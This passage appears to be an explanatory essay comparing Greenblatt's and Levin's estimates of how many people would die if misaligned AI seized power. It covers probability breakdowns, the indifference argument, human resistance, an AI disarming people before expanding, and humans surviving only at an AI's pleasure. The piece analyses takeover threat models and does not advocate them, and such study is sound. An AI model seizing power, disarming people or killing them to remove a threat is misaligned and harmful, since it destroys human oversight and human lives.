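Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die on average, with about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He also counts a person as dead if an AI scans or alters them against their will so drastically that the person would consider it as bad as death, and he counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

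His estimate for industrial expansion starts with an 85 per cent chance that an AI has at least a small reason to keep people alive, whether kindness or trade. He allows a 20 per cent chance that this reason is not enough, for example because the AI is impatient or never gets around to acting on it. That leaves a 68 per cent chance that people are safe from industrial expansion. Allowing for the possibility that the AI cares more strongly, or has no wish to expand quickly, raises this to about 75 per cent.

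| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| An AI that wants people dead or altered | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No estimate, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figure in the last row applies only if industrial expansion has not already wiped people out. The chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds another 26 percentage points to the average.

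The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent figure. Greenblatt told a sceptical reader that perhaps 60 per cent of his confidence came from trade, including trade with aliens and other branches of the world, and 40 per cent from the AI's own kindness. The reader put the chance of any such reason at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Using 12 per cent instead of 85 raises the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to about 90 per cent. The two mostly agreed about how the argument works, and their estimates differ because they disagree about this probability, which neither can measure.

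Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), thinks the middle of Greenblatt's range is the least likely outcome. He expects either very few deaths or nearly complete extermination, because people faced with boiling oceans would resist desperately, and either they would defeat the AI or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He adds that armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and that deaths then rise suddenly. He compares an AI catastrophe to air accidents. About half of the crashes that kill anyone kill everyone on board, and few kill about half the passengers.

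He puts the chance of extinction, or of a few survivors in something like a zoo, at 29 per cent. He sees an 8 per cent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. These figures cover all futures, including those in which AI never takes over. If it does take over, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die.

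The 89 per cent figure assumes that a takeover happens in exactly the 37 per cent of cases where more than 1 per cent of people die, and that half of people die on average in the middle group. It therefore excludes takeovers that kill almost nobody. If those happened in a tenth of all futures, the figure would drop to about 70 per cent. Levin's point about resistance makes it hard to believe that an AI would boil the oceans while billions of armed people did nothing to stop it, but the point is less persuasive if the AI disarms everyone before building its factories.

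He also thinks forecasts like Greenblatt's portray AIs as too rational. When today's models defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious character, and a superintelligence in such a state might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests. This is a fair reason to doubt any argument that assumes an AI will weigh how many resources it stands to gain or lose, including the indifference argument.

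A comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a takeover "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of killing billions, which is similar to Greenblatt's estimate. Greenblatt and Levin both say that the gap between such estimates should not change what most people do about the risk. If the chance of a takeover were 5 per cent, Greenblatt's estimate would imply 200 million deaths on average and Levin's about 360 million.

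### Survival without control

Much of this disagreement is about extinction, which is only one of the things that could go wrong. Enormous numbers of people could die even if humanity survived, or everyone could live but permanently lose the ability to overrule the machines.

The indifference argument implies extinction, but only under strict conditions: the AI must give people no weight at all, have no outside reason to spare them, and be able to take the resources they need to live. An AI that meets these conditions and wants unlimited resources has no reason to stop at half of humanity, so the argument gives little support to predictions that a takeover would kill two or three billion people. Deaths on that scale are more likely to come from a war, a pandemic or a failed attempt to seize power, in which the AI kills people because they are in its way.

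The fourth premise of the argument assumes loss of control, meaning that an AI can take our resources and we cannot stop it. The points about indifference and atoms do not show that an AI will get into that position.

The objection that an AI could spare people with few resources also doesn't address loss of control. Nearly every version of it describes people who depend on an AI's goodwill, curiosity or business interests. Greenblatt thinks an AI could give us a whole star and hardly notice, since a star is about one part in 10^21 of what it could reach. People might live there comfortably for billions of years, but they would have no say over the other stars and would keep their own only as long as the AI wanted them to. Soares compares their position to that of animals in a zoo.
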